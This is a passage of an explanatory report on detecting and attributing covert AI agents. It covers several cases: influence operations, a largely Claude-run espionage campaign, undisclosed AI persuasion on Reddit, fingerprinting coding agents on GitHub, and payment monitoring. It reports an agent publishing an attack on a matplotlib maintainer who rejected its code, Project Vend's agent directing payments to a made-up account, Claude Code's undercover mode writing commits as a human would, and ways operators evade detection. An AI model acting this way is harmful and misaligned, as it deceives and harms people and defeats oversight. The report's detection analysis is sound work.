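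Meta attributes the Doppelganger influence operation to two Russian organisations, the company Social Design Agency and the state-linked non-profit ANO Dialog. Meta holds records of the fake accounts and the ads they ran. It would have these records whichever AI model the operators used, and even if they used none.

Governments supplied much of the public evidence about the organisations behind these operations. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains used by Doppelganger and published internal documents from the Social Design Agency, including planning notes. A platform cannot get such evidence from its own logs. The case is probably a realistic model for attributing a hidden agent program, with a platform grouping the accounts and a government or a leak linking them to the organisation that runs them.

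Meta reports that influence operations increasingly outsource work to freelancers and firms in other countries, so even a correct attribution may identify only a contractor that knows little about its client.

### An espionage campaign that ran too fast for people

Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes what the company called the first largely AI-run espionage campaign. The operators had Claude attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude was acting much more like an AI agent in the strict sense than ChatGPT does when someone uses it to polish a memo.

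Speed was one sign of automation. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day. The rate alone would not have ruled out a scripted bot, but Anthropic could also read the instructions sent to its model and the model's replies.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Some security researchers objected that it had published no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' network addresses or the fingerprints of their files. Without these, other defenders could not search their own logs for the same attackers, and nobody outside Anthropic could test the claim about China. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect its sources or the victims, but readers had to take the attribution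 largely on trust, which was harder after Anthropic corrected the request rate it had reported.

The attacked organisations could have recorded some of the rapid activity themselves. Each would have seen only the part directed at it, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, and would have needed other evidence to identify the operator.

### The experiment that Reddit's users did not notice

Accounts that post slowly are harder to spot. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They wanted to measure how persuasive a language model could be. The accounts did not disclose that AI had written the comments, and some pretended to be people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor.

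That is only about 15 comments a day across all the accounts. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers in March 2025 and announced it to users the following month. The moderators listed 13 accounts and said that Reddit had already removed others. Reddit said its systems had detected many of the fake accounts, but there is no public sign that it had connected any of them to the university before the researchers came forward.

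The researchers said they had checked each comment before posting it, so the agents were not fully independent. This review makes little difference to an outside investigator, because a checked comment and an unchecked one can look identical. The researchers also wrote to the moderators afterwards, which an organisation with something to hide would not do.

### Swarms of AI personas

Researchers now worry about larger groups of agents that need less supervision. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues describe AI personas that keep a consistent identity and memory, work towards a shared goal, and adjust to how people respond. Each persona can write in its own style, so searching for copied text would miss them. The paper recommends continuously monitoring for statistically unusual coordination instead.

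Covertly deployed agents are harder to link by their behavior when they share fewer habits. Fifty agents could support the same policy on different days, for different reasons and in conversations with different people, and would then look like fifty people who happen to agree. An investigator might still find a shared payment card or phone supplier, since that evidence does not depend on what the agents write.

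An older case shows that detection can depend heavily on an operator's carelessness. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) identified a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used a language model to write posts. They searched for posts in which the model had accidentally identified itself as an AI, and would have missed the network if its operator had filtered out one stock phrase. Existing tools for recognising AI text could not reliably tell these accounts from human ones.

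There are few good measurements of how well detection works against real swarms, partly because few swarms have been confirmed. Meta wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet seen threat actors use agentic AI extensively at scale. Meta can report only what it has recognised, so its statement is weaker evidence about well-hidden agents than about easily detected ones.

In the same report, Meta describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to use once they had aged. These accounts had posted little or no text for a classifier to analyze. Patterns in how an operator creates and stores accounts can therefore expose a network before any agent starts posting.

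### How much of this evidence would survive

If the operators had run their own models, investigators would have lost some of the evidence in these cases and kept the rest:

| Case | What pointed to the operator | Who held it | What would remain without an AI company's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in Latin America | Prompts in Russian and reports to superiors | OpenAI | Emails to schools, published articles and the centre's employees |
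| Iranian fake journalists | Prompts in Persian and shared control of seven names | OpenAI | Articles and pitch emails, divided among a dozen outlets |
| Doppelganger | Fake accounts and ads, plus internal company documents | Meta and governments | Nearly all of it |
| Espionage with Claude | Instructions to the model and its actions | Anthropic | Intrusion logs, divided among about 30 targets |
| Zurich experiment | The researchers' own disclosure | The university | Comments and Reddit's account records |

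Even an operator that rents its models can spread the evidence across several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different companies' models for different parts of their work. Each company then sees only some of the prompts, and the companies would have to compare records to reconstruct the operation.

Meta can group accounts without seeing any prompts. Its main methods should work on AI agents that share devices, phone numbers or payment details, though less well on agents that share none of these.

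Identifying the group's operator is the weaker step, and political context often helps with it. Stories in Peru and Poland that discredit Ukraine suit the Russian government, so investigators have a lead before they have any technical evidence. Such context would help less with hidden agents that compare prices, fill in forms or write software, because thousands of organisations could plausibly want that work done.

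## Agent activity on public code platforms

Agents that write software can leave an unusually detailed public record, because platforms such as GitHub show who changed a project's code, when, and with what explanation. A commit is one saved change with a short description. In a pull request (PR), someone asks a project's maintainers to accept one or more commits, and in a bug report, someone tells them about a fault. Outsiders can often recognise an agent from these records, but so many people now use AI to write code that finding one is weak evidence that anyone is hiding it.

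### The marks on a contribution

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes how GitHub's agent, Copilot, handles a problem assigned by a maintainer. The agent writes the code and opens a pull request with a description. When a reviewer objects, the agent replies and adds another commit. GitHub records the time and account name for every step.

Some marks announce the agent. The account may belong to a bot, the branch (the separate line of work that holds the change) may have the tool's name in it, and the description may contain template text or a link to the agent's session. A commit message may also end with a co-author line, as in this made-up example:

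```
Show booking times in the restaurant's time zone

Co-Authored-By: Claude
```

An agent's habits can also help identify it. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that 97% of Copilot's PRs started with a commit called "Initial plan", while OpenAI's Codex wrote short titles, short descriptions and commit messages of about 35 characters. The size of a change, the time between actions and activity around the clock can also help. But an agent's weekly pattern of activity partly reflects its customers. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) reports that Copilot's PRs fall by 22% at weekends, while Claude Code's barely change.

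The type of work in a pull request (PR) is a poor clue to whether an agent wrote it. Of the agents' PRs in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), 43% added features and 24% fixed bugs, which are also common tasks for human programmers. Whether maintainers accept a PR is also a poor clue, because acceptance rates vary with the agent and the task.

### Counting the agents that sign their work

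AIDev, a dataset built by Li and colleagues, contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents, from 116,211 projects, up to August 1, 2025. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes an earlier version with about half as many. In that version, Codex had about 17 times as many pull requests as Devin, the agent with the second most, though Codex had been out for only a couple of months.

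Claude Code has since overtaken both. Amplifying (2026) attributes 225.8 million public commits and PRs to agents as of December 1, 83% of them to Claude Code. These totals are a poor basis for ranking agents, because Amplifying counts PRs for Codex but counts the checkpoints saved after each prompt for Replit's agent. Claude Code also signs its commits by default, which makes them easy to count.

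The share of public code that agents write depends heavily on which projects are sampled. Amplifying found an agent's mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent pull requests. In 5,682 projects behind the most widely used software packages, *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found declared AI involvement in 0.48% of commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects had adopted a coding agent by February 2026. For newer projects, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) reports more than twice the adoption found in the same team's earlier work, with strong signs that some adoption still went undetected.

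All of these figures are minimums, because counting marks misses agents that leave none. They also depend on which marks are counted. For the first half of 2026, a RedMonk analysis of fifteen large projects looked for two kinds of mark and put declared AI involvement below 1%. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* looked for four kinds in many more projects and found 4.13%.

### Recognising an agent without its label

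*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) trained a classifier to identify which of five agents made a pull request (PR), using 33,580 PRs from the more popular projects in the AIDev dataset. Its 41 features described the commit messages, the layout of the PR, the code and the time of submission. The classifier's F1 score was 97.2% when each agent was weighted by its number of PRs, 65% of which came from Codex, and about 89% when the five agents were weighted equally.

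The most informative feature was the share of commit messages with more than one line, and the study concluded that Codex wrote unusually detailed messages. In August, *AgenTag* showed that Codex had instead stood out because its messages were short. The January classifier had been treating other agents' labels as part of their writing style. The restaurant commit above, for example, has one line of description, but its co-author line makes it a multi-line message. Before Ghaleb removed such labels, an average of 55% of Copilot's messages and 84% of Devin's had more than one line. Afterwards, the figures were 2% and 28%.

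AgenTag tests agents with their labels removed. Ghaleb deleted the co-author lines, links, templates and tool names from each pull request (PR), then converted the remaining text into a list of numbers. A neural network learned to place PRs by the same agent close together. AgenTag attributes a new PR to the agent whose average position is nearest, or marks it as unfamiliar if it is far from all of them. The table gives the results when AgenTag used only the text of descriptions and commit messages.

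| Agent | PRs | How AIDev identified it | F1 with labels | F1 without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,793 | Link to OpenAI's platform | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Copilot | 4,967 | Bot account | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Devin | 4,822 | Bot account | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | Mostly the name recorded on commits | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Claude Code | 458 | Co-author line | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Removing the labels barely changed the classifier's scores for Codex and Copilot but greatly lowered its score for Claude Code. AIDev had found Claude Code's pull requests only through the co-author line, so the score with labels partly measures the classifier's ability to read that line. Claude Code also had the fewest examples, and the data end in July 2025, long before it became the most visible agent on GitHub. A newer dataset might give quite different results.

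The code itself was weak evidence. In a more balanced sample, F1 was 0.59 using code alone and 0.89 using the text around it. An operator could remove most of the evidence by rewriting the descriptions and commit messages, without changing the code.

AgenTag handled unfamiliar agents fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.84, and it could add a new agent from ten labelled PRs. If a whistleblower supplied ten PRs by a hidden agent, an investigator could use them to search for others by the same agent. The investigator would need to check the results by hand, because the average F1 across all five agents was only 0.67 after a new agent was added this way.

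Ghaleb also trained the system to separate agents' PRs from people's, with an F1 of 0.89. If its errors fall equally on both groups, a flag multiplies the odds that an agent wrote a PR by about eight. The F1 was 0.81 on projects the system had not seen in training, when it used only the PR's title and description. These agents were not trying to hide, and Ghaleb removed their labels after they had finished, whereas a covert operator could tell an agent from the start to write like a busy human programmer.

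There is no good estimate of how much AI-written code on GitHub is unlabeled. Of 6,618 PRs that AIDev had classed as human, 334 (5%) contained an explicit sign of AI help, usually from someone running an agent under their own account. A classifier that was not given those signs rated 693 (10.5%) as more likely than not an agent's work. Ghaleb treats the larger number as an upper bound, but it could be too low, because the classifier was trained on the same doubtful "human" labels. The classifier did detect some real AI use, since 39% of the PRs it was most confident about contained an explicit sign.

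### Claude Code's undercover mode

A missing label is usually unremarkable, because users can turn off the co-author line with one setting. But in 2026, the public learned that Anthropic had built Claude Code with its own way to omit the label. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that on March 31 the company accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update, which exposed the program's source code.

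Claude Code's source code included an "undercover mode" for work on public projects. The mode removes every attribution to Claude and gives the model no information about which model it is. Anthropic's comment at the top of the file, reposted as *source dump of claude code*, explains that the mode is meant to avoid leaking the code names of unreleased models, project names and other internal information. It turns on automatically unless Claude Code is working in a repository on Anthropic's internal list, and it can't be forced off.

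Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* reports that critics pointed to an instruction to write commit messages "as a human developer would" and said that Anthropic was passing off its agent as a person, while others thought the file was mainly about protecting code names. Both readings can be right, because the mode hides the AI's involvement whatever its purpose. The references to internal repositories suggest that Anthropic meant the mode for its own staff, and *Inside Claude Code* suggests that it may have helped the company test advanced models.

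The leaked code shows that undercover mode existed, but not how often anyone used it or on which projects. AgenTag's score of 0.45 for unlabelled Claude Code may be too high for work done in this mode, because the mode removes the label and also changes the instructions for writing the message.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, recognised it as an AI agent and rejected the code. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a 1,100-word attack on him.

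In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains how he reconstructed the agent's activity from public GitHub data. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published its attack on him eight hours in. One person could hardly have kept that up, and a scripted bot would not have researched and insulted somebody for rejecting its code. The agent's busiest hours did not help locate its operator, because it mostly responded to other people and so was most active when American GitHub users were.

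None of this showed who was running the agent or whether that person had ordered the attack. Shambaugh invited the operator to write to him, anonymously if they preferred. To prove ownership, they could send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the sender controlled the account, even if they gave no name.

The operator came forward anonymously in a post on the agent's blog, and Shambaugh reports their account in a later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator said the agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, and that they switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

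Shambaugh thought there was a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. His evidence included small details of the writing. The operator's post had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts had straight apostrophes, which suggests that different authors wrote them. He also found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them.

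An amateur with one virtual machine stayed publicly anonymous even after a widely read story and a careful investigation. Shambaugh could see only what GitHub shows to everyone, though GitHub itself probably had the account's sign-up email and the IP addresses used to log in.

### Bug reports to curl

The curl project maintains a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations. It used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for a report of a real security flaw, and in 2025 it received a flood of worthless AI-written reports. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one that included a convincing but fake debugging session and blamed a function that did not exist.

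Stenberg told an audience that he could spot such reports by their apologetic tone, perfect English, capitalised titles and endless bullet points. It was harder to find out who or what had sent them. He added a question asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. People he banned could come back the next day with a new account. The project ended its payments in January 2026.

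The reports then improved. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities by April, up from one in 20 or 30 at the low point, and reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg writes in a later post, *ignore the slop*, that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI.

If Stenberg is right, AI involvement no longer distinguishes one reporter from another. It also doesn't show that an agent was at work, because a person may have found the flaw and asked a chatbot to write it up. Stenberg has no records from the reporters' side to check his judgement against. He says that reporters rarely name the tool they used and that he doesn't really care. That is reasonable for a maintainer who has bugs to fix, but it leaves investigators with very little evidence about which tools were used.

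### XBOW, a bug finder that gave its name

In 2025, the startup XBOW entered its AI bug finder under its own name on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. The system reached first place in the US ranking in June, and *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that it reached first place worldwide by August.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says that the system had submitted nearly 1,060 findings. Its figures don't support its claim that the companies concerned had confirmed every submission, since they include 208 duplicates, 209 reports that the companies classed as informative and 36 that did not apply. XBOW's staff chose the targets and, as HackerOne requires for automated tools, reviewed each finding before sending it.

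Outsiders might have become suspicious even without the disclosure, because companies gave severity ratings to 885 of XBOW's findings from one 90-day period, or almost ten a day. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins says that such tools "excel in volume". In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, he adds that they do best on flaws with predictable behaviour, such as one that lets an attacker's code run in a web page.

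HackerOne could see this volume, while each company saw only the reports sent to it. But even HackerOne could not have told from the reports alone whether they came from an AI startup or a team of people with good scanning software. It ranks XBOW separately from individual researchers because it knows a company is behind the account.

### Volume, skill and coordination

Suppose that AI writes every PR from a hidden program and 20% of all other public PRs. Learning that AI wrote a particular PR then multiplies the odds that it came from the program by five. If unlabelled use raises that share to 50%, the odds only double. Because the odds were very low to begin with, they remain very low in both cases.

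Unusual volume is slightly stronger evidence of an agent, but the volume that counts as unusual keeps rising. Ten vulnerability reports a day from one account was remarkable in 2025. By 2026, curl alone was getting more than one a day. A careful operator can also divide the work among many accounts.

Exceptional skill would be a more interesting sign, because a developer with an unreleased model could do things that ordinary customers could not, but it may be hard to see in a single contribution. In May 2026, someone with early access to Anthropic's Mythos, then available only to selected organisations, used it to examine curl. Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and Stenberg's team accepted one, which was of low severity. curl is unusually well tested, but Mozilla, which also had access, said in a passage quoted under *High-Quality Chaos* that an elite human researcher could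 have found any of the bugs it had seen. A better sign would be a run of difficult discoveries across many unrelated projects, from accounts with no history, at a pace that users of public models could not match. This would stop being unusual once a public model caught up.

Coordination is probably the most useful of the three, since the methods for linking fake accounts also work on GitHub. Shared details that strangers could not know are much stronger evidence of a link than similar writing, which is not enough on its own because two strangers using Claude Code will produce similar commit messages. OpenAI's internal package server, which appeared in the links left by the agents that attacked Hugging Face, was one such detail. A developer can try to keep these details out of public code, and Anthropic wrote undercover mode for this purpose.

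These studies and counts cover only public projects, and a covert developer whose agents write software for its own use can keep the code on its own servers. Its agents would show up in public only if their work required it, for instance if they were looking for flaws in other people's software or trying to get code accepted into it. Finding no trace of an organisation's agents on GitHub is therefore almost no evidence that it has none.

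## Bank and card monitoring of payments made by agents

A company can keep its agents' code on its own servers, but if the agents buy things from other companies, the payments leave records at a bank. An AI agent is not a legal person and can't open an account, so whatever it spends comes from the account of a person or an organisation. The bank has normally checked the account holder's identity, which makes payment records some of the best evidence of who operates an agent. However, banks look for criminal money and breaches of sanctions, and an undeclared agent program that pays its bills may involve neither.

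### What a bank knows about its customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require financial firms to identify their customers. When a person opens an account, a US bank collects a name, date of birth, address and identification number, then checks them against documents or other records. A mobile driver's licence may be one of those documents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN, banking agencies release FAQs on digital credentials, customer ID* (2026). For a company, the bank collects the name, address and tax number, and usually the registration papers.

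The Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed US rule, traces these identification duties to the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which also made anti-money-laundering (AML) programs mandatory. Under these programs, banks monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau.

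A company's beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control it. A US bank normally has to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a company, plus one person who runs it. If six people own equal shares, none of them reaches 25%, and the bank may record only the manager.

The bank's information about a company's owners can also be out of date. Olivo (2026), in *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Owner ID Rules For Banks*, reports that in February FinCEN excused banks from identifying a company's owners repeatedly. Since March 2025, companies formed in the United States have not had to report their owners to FinCEN, so the bank's file may be one of the few records of who owns them.

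### Where the link to the operator weakens

A shell company has little or no business of its own. If a developer's employee sets one up as a small consultancy and uses it to pay for everything the developer's agents buy, the bank has the employee's real name but may have no reason to connect the account with the developer.

An operator could also use someone else's account. Criminals already pay people, known as money mules, to lend their accounts. A February 2026 analysis in Business Standard suggested that agents could operate millions of mule accounts and move money between them in frequent small transfers. Agents could send the transfers, but most of the expense would be in getting millions of accounts past banks' identity checks, which somebody would still have to do.

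Some prepaid cards have no named holder. Payment intermediaries cause a different problem by splitting the record between companies. If a company loads $1,000 onto an online marketplace and its agents spend the money there, the bank sees one payment to the marketplace, and only the marketplace sees what the agents bought.

The main thresholds differ between the United States and the European Union. The US figures are long-standing, and some of the EU's rules change in July 2027.

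| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Share that makes someone a beneficial owner | 25% or more | More than 25%; 25% or more from July 2027 |
| Smallest suspicious transaction a bank must report | $5,000 | No minimum |
| Large cash payments | Banks report those above $10,000 | Businesses may not accept more than €10,000 from July 2027 |
| Prepaid cards that may need no named holder | Some cards holding up to $1,000 | Some cards holding up to €150, with a limit of €50 for online payments |

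Agents pay electronically, so the rules on cash hardly matter for them. The EU's lack of a minimum amount for reporting suspicious transactions matters more, because an agent's individual purchases may be tiny. However, a bank there still needs a reason to suspect a crime before it reports a payment.

### From a payment to a suspicious activity report

A typical bank monitors transactions in four steps:

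1. **Rules.** Software compares each payment with fixed rules about amount, speed and pattern. One rule might look for any card payment above $5,000, and another for more than 40 payments in a day.
2. **A risk score.** The software adds points for each rule that fires and for facts about the customer, such as the country it trades with. If the total is high enough, the software creates an alert.
3. **Review.** An analyst looks at the customer's history and may ask the customer for an explanation. Most alerts end here.
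4. **A report.** If the analyst can't explain the activity, the bank sends FinCEN a suspicious activity report (SAR), generally within 30 days. The bank may not tell the customer.

US banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they suspect, for example, that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to avoid the reporting rules. They must also report one that has no apparent lawful purpose, or that is unusual for the customer, if they know of no reasonable explanation. A hidden agent program's purchases might be reportable on that last ground, but only if the company couldn't explain them.

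Card companies' separate fraud checks, which look for stolen cards and accounts, are more likely to react to an agent's behaviour. PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* explains that agents operate continuously and retry efficiently, patterns that fraud systems have learned to treat as suspicious. But a company that gives its own card to its agent has not stolen anything, so a phone call to the company would normally resolve an alert.

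### How many alerts lead anywhere

In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking trade group, published the best-known figures on how often alerts lead to reports and follow-up. The 19 financial institutions in its sample reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the institutions that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. If that rate held across the whole sample, about one alert in 625 led an investigator to contact the bank.

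That makes the system look more wasteful than it probably is. Investigators can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank, and a report that seems useless today may help in a case three years later. In a 2020 report, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that more than 72% of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations. The trade group also represents banks that want lighter rules. Still, the system already produces 24 unreported alerts for every report, so it has little spare capacity for a vague new kind of suspicion.

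### Two hundred agents and five company cards

Suppose a company secretly runs 200 agents that collect information from websites, and pays for what they need with five company cards. In one month, the agents make 1,563 payments totaling $20,500. The prices and rules in this example are invented.

| Purchase | Payments | What might raise the risk score | Ordinary business that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
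| Web proxies | 4 of $1,500 | A kind of seller the customer has not used before | A price-comparison site |
| Phone numbers | 40 of $50 | Repeated identical amounts | A delivery firm that hides its drivers' own numbers |
| Cloud credit | 19 of $500 | Repeated identical amounts, often at night | A startup with automatic top-ups |
| Small online tasks | 1,500 of $2 | Many tiny payments, as when thieves test stolen cards | A firm that pays people to label photos |

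The rule about payments above $5,000 never fires, because the largest payment is $1,500. Each card is used for about ten payments a day, so the rule about 40 payments a day fires only if the bank counts payments across all five cards together, which gives about 52.

Suppose the bank adds these signals together, giving the company 25 points for the number of payments and 20 for the repeated amounts. The company told the bank to expect about $8,000 a month in card spending and has gone far over that, which adds 30 points. The total is 75, above the 60 points at which the bank creates an alert.

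An analyst reviews the alert and finds that the company has paid its taxes and suppliers for years. The company truthfully says that it does online research, and it sends invoices for all four kinds of purchase. The analyst finds no crime or unexplained money and closes the alert, which is the right decision by the bank's standards.

The result is even less promising if the task marketplace uses prepaid balances. Three top-ups of $1,000 replace the 1,500 small payments, and the company's score drops by 25 points to 50, so no analyst sees the account. The most agent-like part of the spending would appear only in the marketplace's records.

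The bank doesn't learn in any of these cases that an agent was involved, because a card record doesn't show who or what chose the purchase. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) write in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note, that people typically still review and finalise purchases that an agent has prepared. The bank would receive the same record whether an employee chose the proxy service or only approved an agent's choice.

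The combination of purchases does narrow the search. If the bank has 200,000 business customers and one in 1,000 of the innocent ones buys all four things, a search for the combination would return about 200 innocent companies along with the guilty one. If a whistleblower then says that the program started in March, and one in 20 of those innocent companies also started buying in March, only about ten would remain. An investigator could check those by hand, perhaps by asking the proxy seller which websites each company visited.

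### What regulators have said about agents' payments

Financial regulators became much more interested in agents during 2026, mostly because an agent might spend money without its user's consent. In a November speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that large banks had seen agents try to act in retail customers' accounts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), the banks can't always verify an agent's identity or whether the customer gave it permission. Barr didn't say how many attempts the banks had seen, so we know that they can sometimes notice agents but not how often they miss them.

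The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for agents the following week. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that start moving money, arranging loans or making investments at speed and scale. Firms have to work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation. In October, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA also plans a framework covering an agent's identity and the authority its user has given it.

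PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reduces officials' worries to two questions: how to hold an institution accountable for the agents it deploys, and how the institution can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. The company with the five cards would satisfy officials on both, because it accepts responsibility for its card bills and has authorised every purchase.

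*Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes*, from the intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force (FATF), examines how AI affects money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. In 2024, FinCEN asked banks to watch for deepfakes (AI-made images, video or audio) in identity checks. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (Federal Register, 2026), a joint proposal by FinCEN and bank regulators, would extend identity checks to companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. These checks identify the customer, regardless of what software the customer uses.

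The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, has published *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), which considers agents that manage a bank's own cash. Such an agent might decide which of two large payments to send first, and the bank running it would know that it existed.

### What "know your agent" would add

"Know your agent" (KYA) proposals would extend identity checks from customers to their AI agents. A KYA check would establish which agent is acting, who authorised it and what limits it has. For instance, a bank might record that a particular shopping agent acts for Ms Silva and may spend up to $200 a week on groceries. RNWY, a company that promotes KYA, traces the idea to a February 2025 paper by Tomer Jordi Chaffer of McGill University.

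Existing checks assume that a person approves each payment. Davidovic and Tourpe describe a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay", in which the user sets a goal and the agent decides when to buy. They list "know your agent" (KYA) among the blind spots in current regulation and suggest that payment networks build global registries of agents, with identity checks and fraud monitoring. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* gives the example of a customer whose assistant checks her balance every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings. Without a record of that instruction, a monitoring system could easily misclassify the regular automatic transfers.

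A KYA record would help an investigator by listing the agent's name with the account holder's. It would also help with disputes, since PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

These checks are still at an early stage. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that Visa, the payment companies BILL and Billtrust, and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys were running pilots in November. Like the signed payment protocols that card networks have built, the checks can recognise an agent whose operator registers it. The operator of a hidden agent would pay by card as if a person were buying. Even compulsory registration would depend on someone noticing unregistered agents, which banks have no good way to do yet.

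### An agent with a real shop

AI companies have already openly let agents handle real money. *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent took payments through Venmo, a payment app, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

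The shop lost money. A follow-up, also called *Project Vend* (2025), reports that employees goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A bank monitoring the shop's account would have seen small sales and a falling balance, which are common for a new shop. The agent also told customers to pay into an account it had invented. This is a better clue, because a human shopkeeper rarely gets their own payment details wrong, but to a bank the customers' failed or misdirected payments would have looked like typing mistakes.

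In Project Vend, a single agent ran a small business, and Anthropic published its mistakes. The project can't show how a large program would spend money, or how the agent's payments would have looked if its operator had wanted them to seem ordinary.

### What a new reporting category would require

Banks monitor payments according to government priorities, and detecting covert AI agents is not one of them. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes a continued US focus on fraud and national security. A bank that reported every customer with unusual software purchases would send FinCEN many reports about lawful businesses.

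Regulators can alert banks to a new problem without writing a new rule. American Banker's *Regulators issue guidance on detecting illicit payrolls* describes 2026 guidance on warning signs that a business is paying undocumented workers off the books. The regulators say the guidance creates no new obligations and relies on existing identification and anti-money-laundering duties. FinCEN says banks reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity linked to such schemes in 2025.

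The same approach would not work for agents today, because illicit payrolls already break the law and running agents generally doesn't. A legislature would first have to specify which programs an organisation must declare and make it an offence to hide one. Banks would then need access to a register of declared programs and warning signs more specific than proxies and phone numbers. FinCEN could ask banks to include a standard phrase in their reports so that investigators could find those reports, as it did for deepfakes.

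The cost of adding a new category of alert would depend mostly on the number of false alerts. The 19 institutions in the 2018 sample spent about $2.4 billion a year on anti-money-laundering work, or $150 per alert. At that rate, a million new alerts a year would cost $150 million. If they uncovered ten hidden programs, each discovery would cost $15 million. The $150 includes fixed costs such as computer systems, so an extra alert might be cheaper, but an analyst might also need longer to check a customer's software than a cash deposit. False alerts would also harm innocent customers, since banks sometimes close accounts that keep producing alerts.

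A narrower duty would take much less work. If the law applied only to, say, 50 large AI developers, their banks could compare the developers' purchases with their declared programs and ask about any that didn't fit. Ten unexplained purchases a year at each developer would mean 500 questions instead of a million alerts. The banks would miss any program that a developer paid for through a shell company, unless they could connect that company to the developer.

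## Tracing cryptocurrency wallets controlled by agents

An AI agent can hold and spend cryptocurrency without anyone opening a bank account for it. Most cryptocurrency payments are public, unlike bank records, but they aren't tied to a customer's name as bank payments are. Investigators can often work out which payments share an owner, and sometimes who the owner is, but it is much harder to show that an AI agent made the payments.

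### From addresses to a name

A cryptocurrency wallet is software that holds private keys, which are secret numbers like those agents use to sign web requests. Each key controls an address, a string of characters that anyone can send money to. When the wallet signs a payment, a public ledger called a blockchain records the addresses, amount and time. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes ready-made tools that give agents wallets, including Coinbase's AgentKit, and some products that require no engineering work. The operator normally supplies the money, though Alibaba's ROME agent mined cryptocurrency on its developer's chips.

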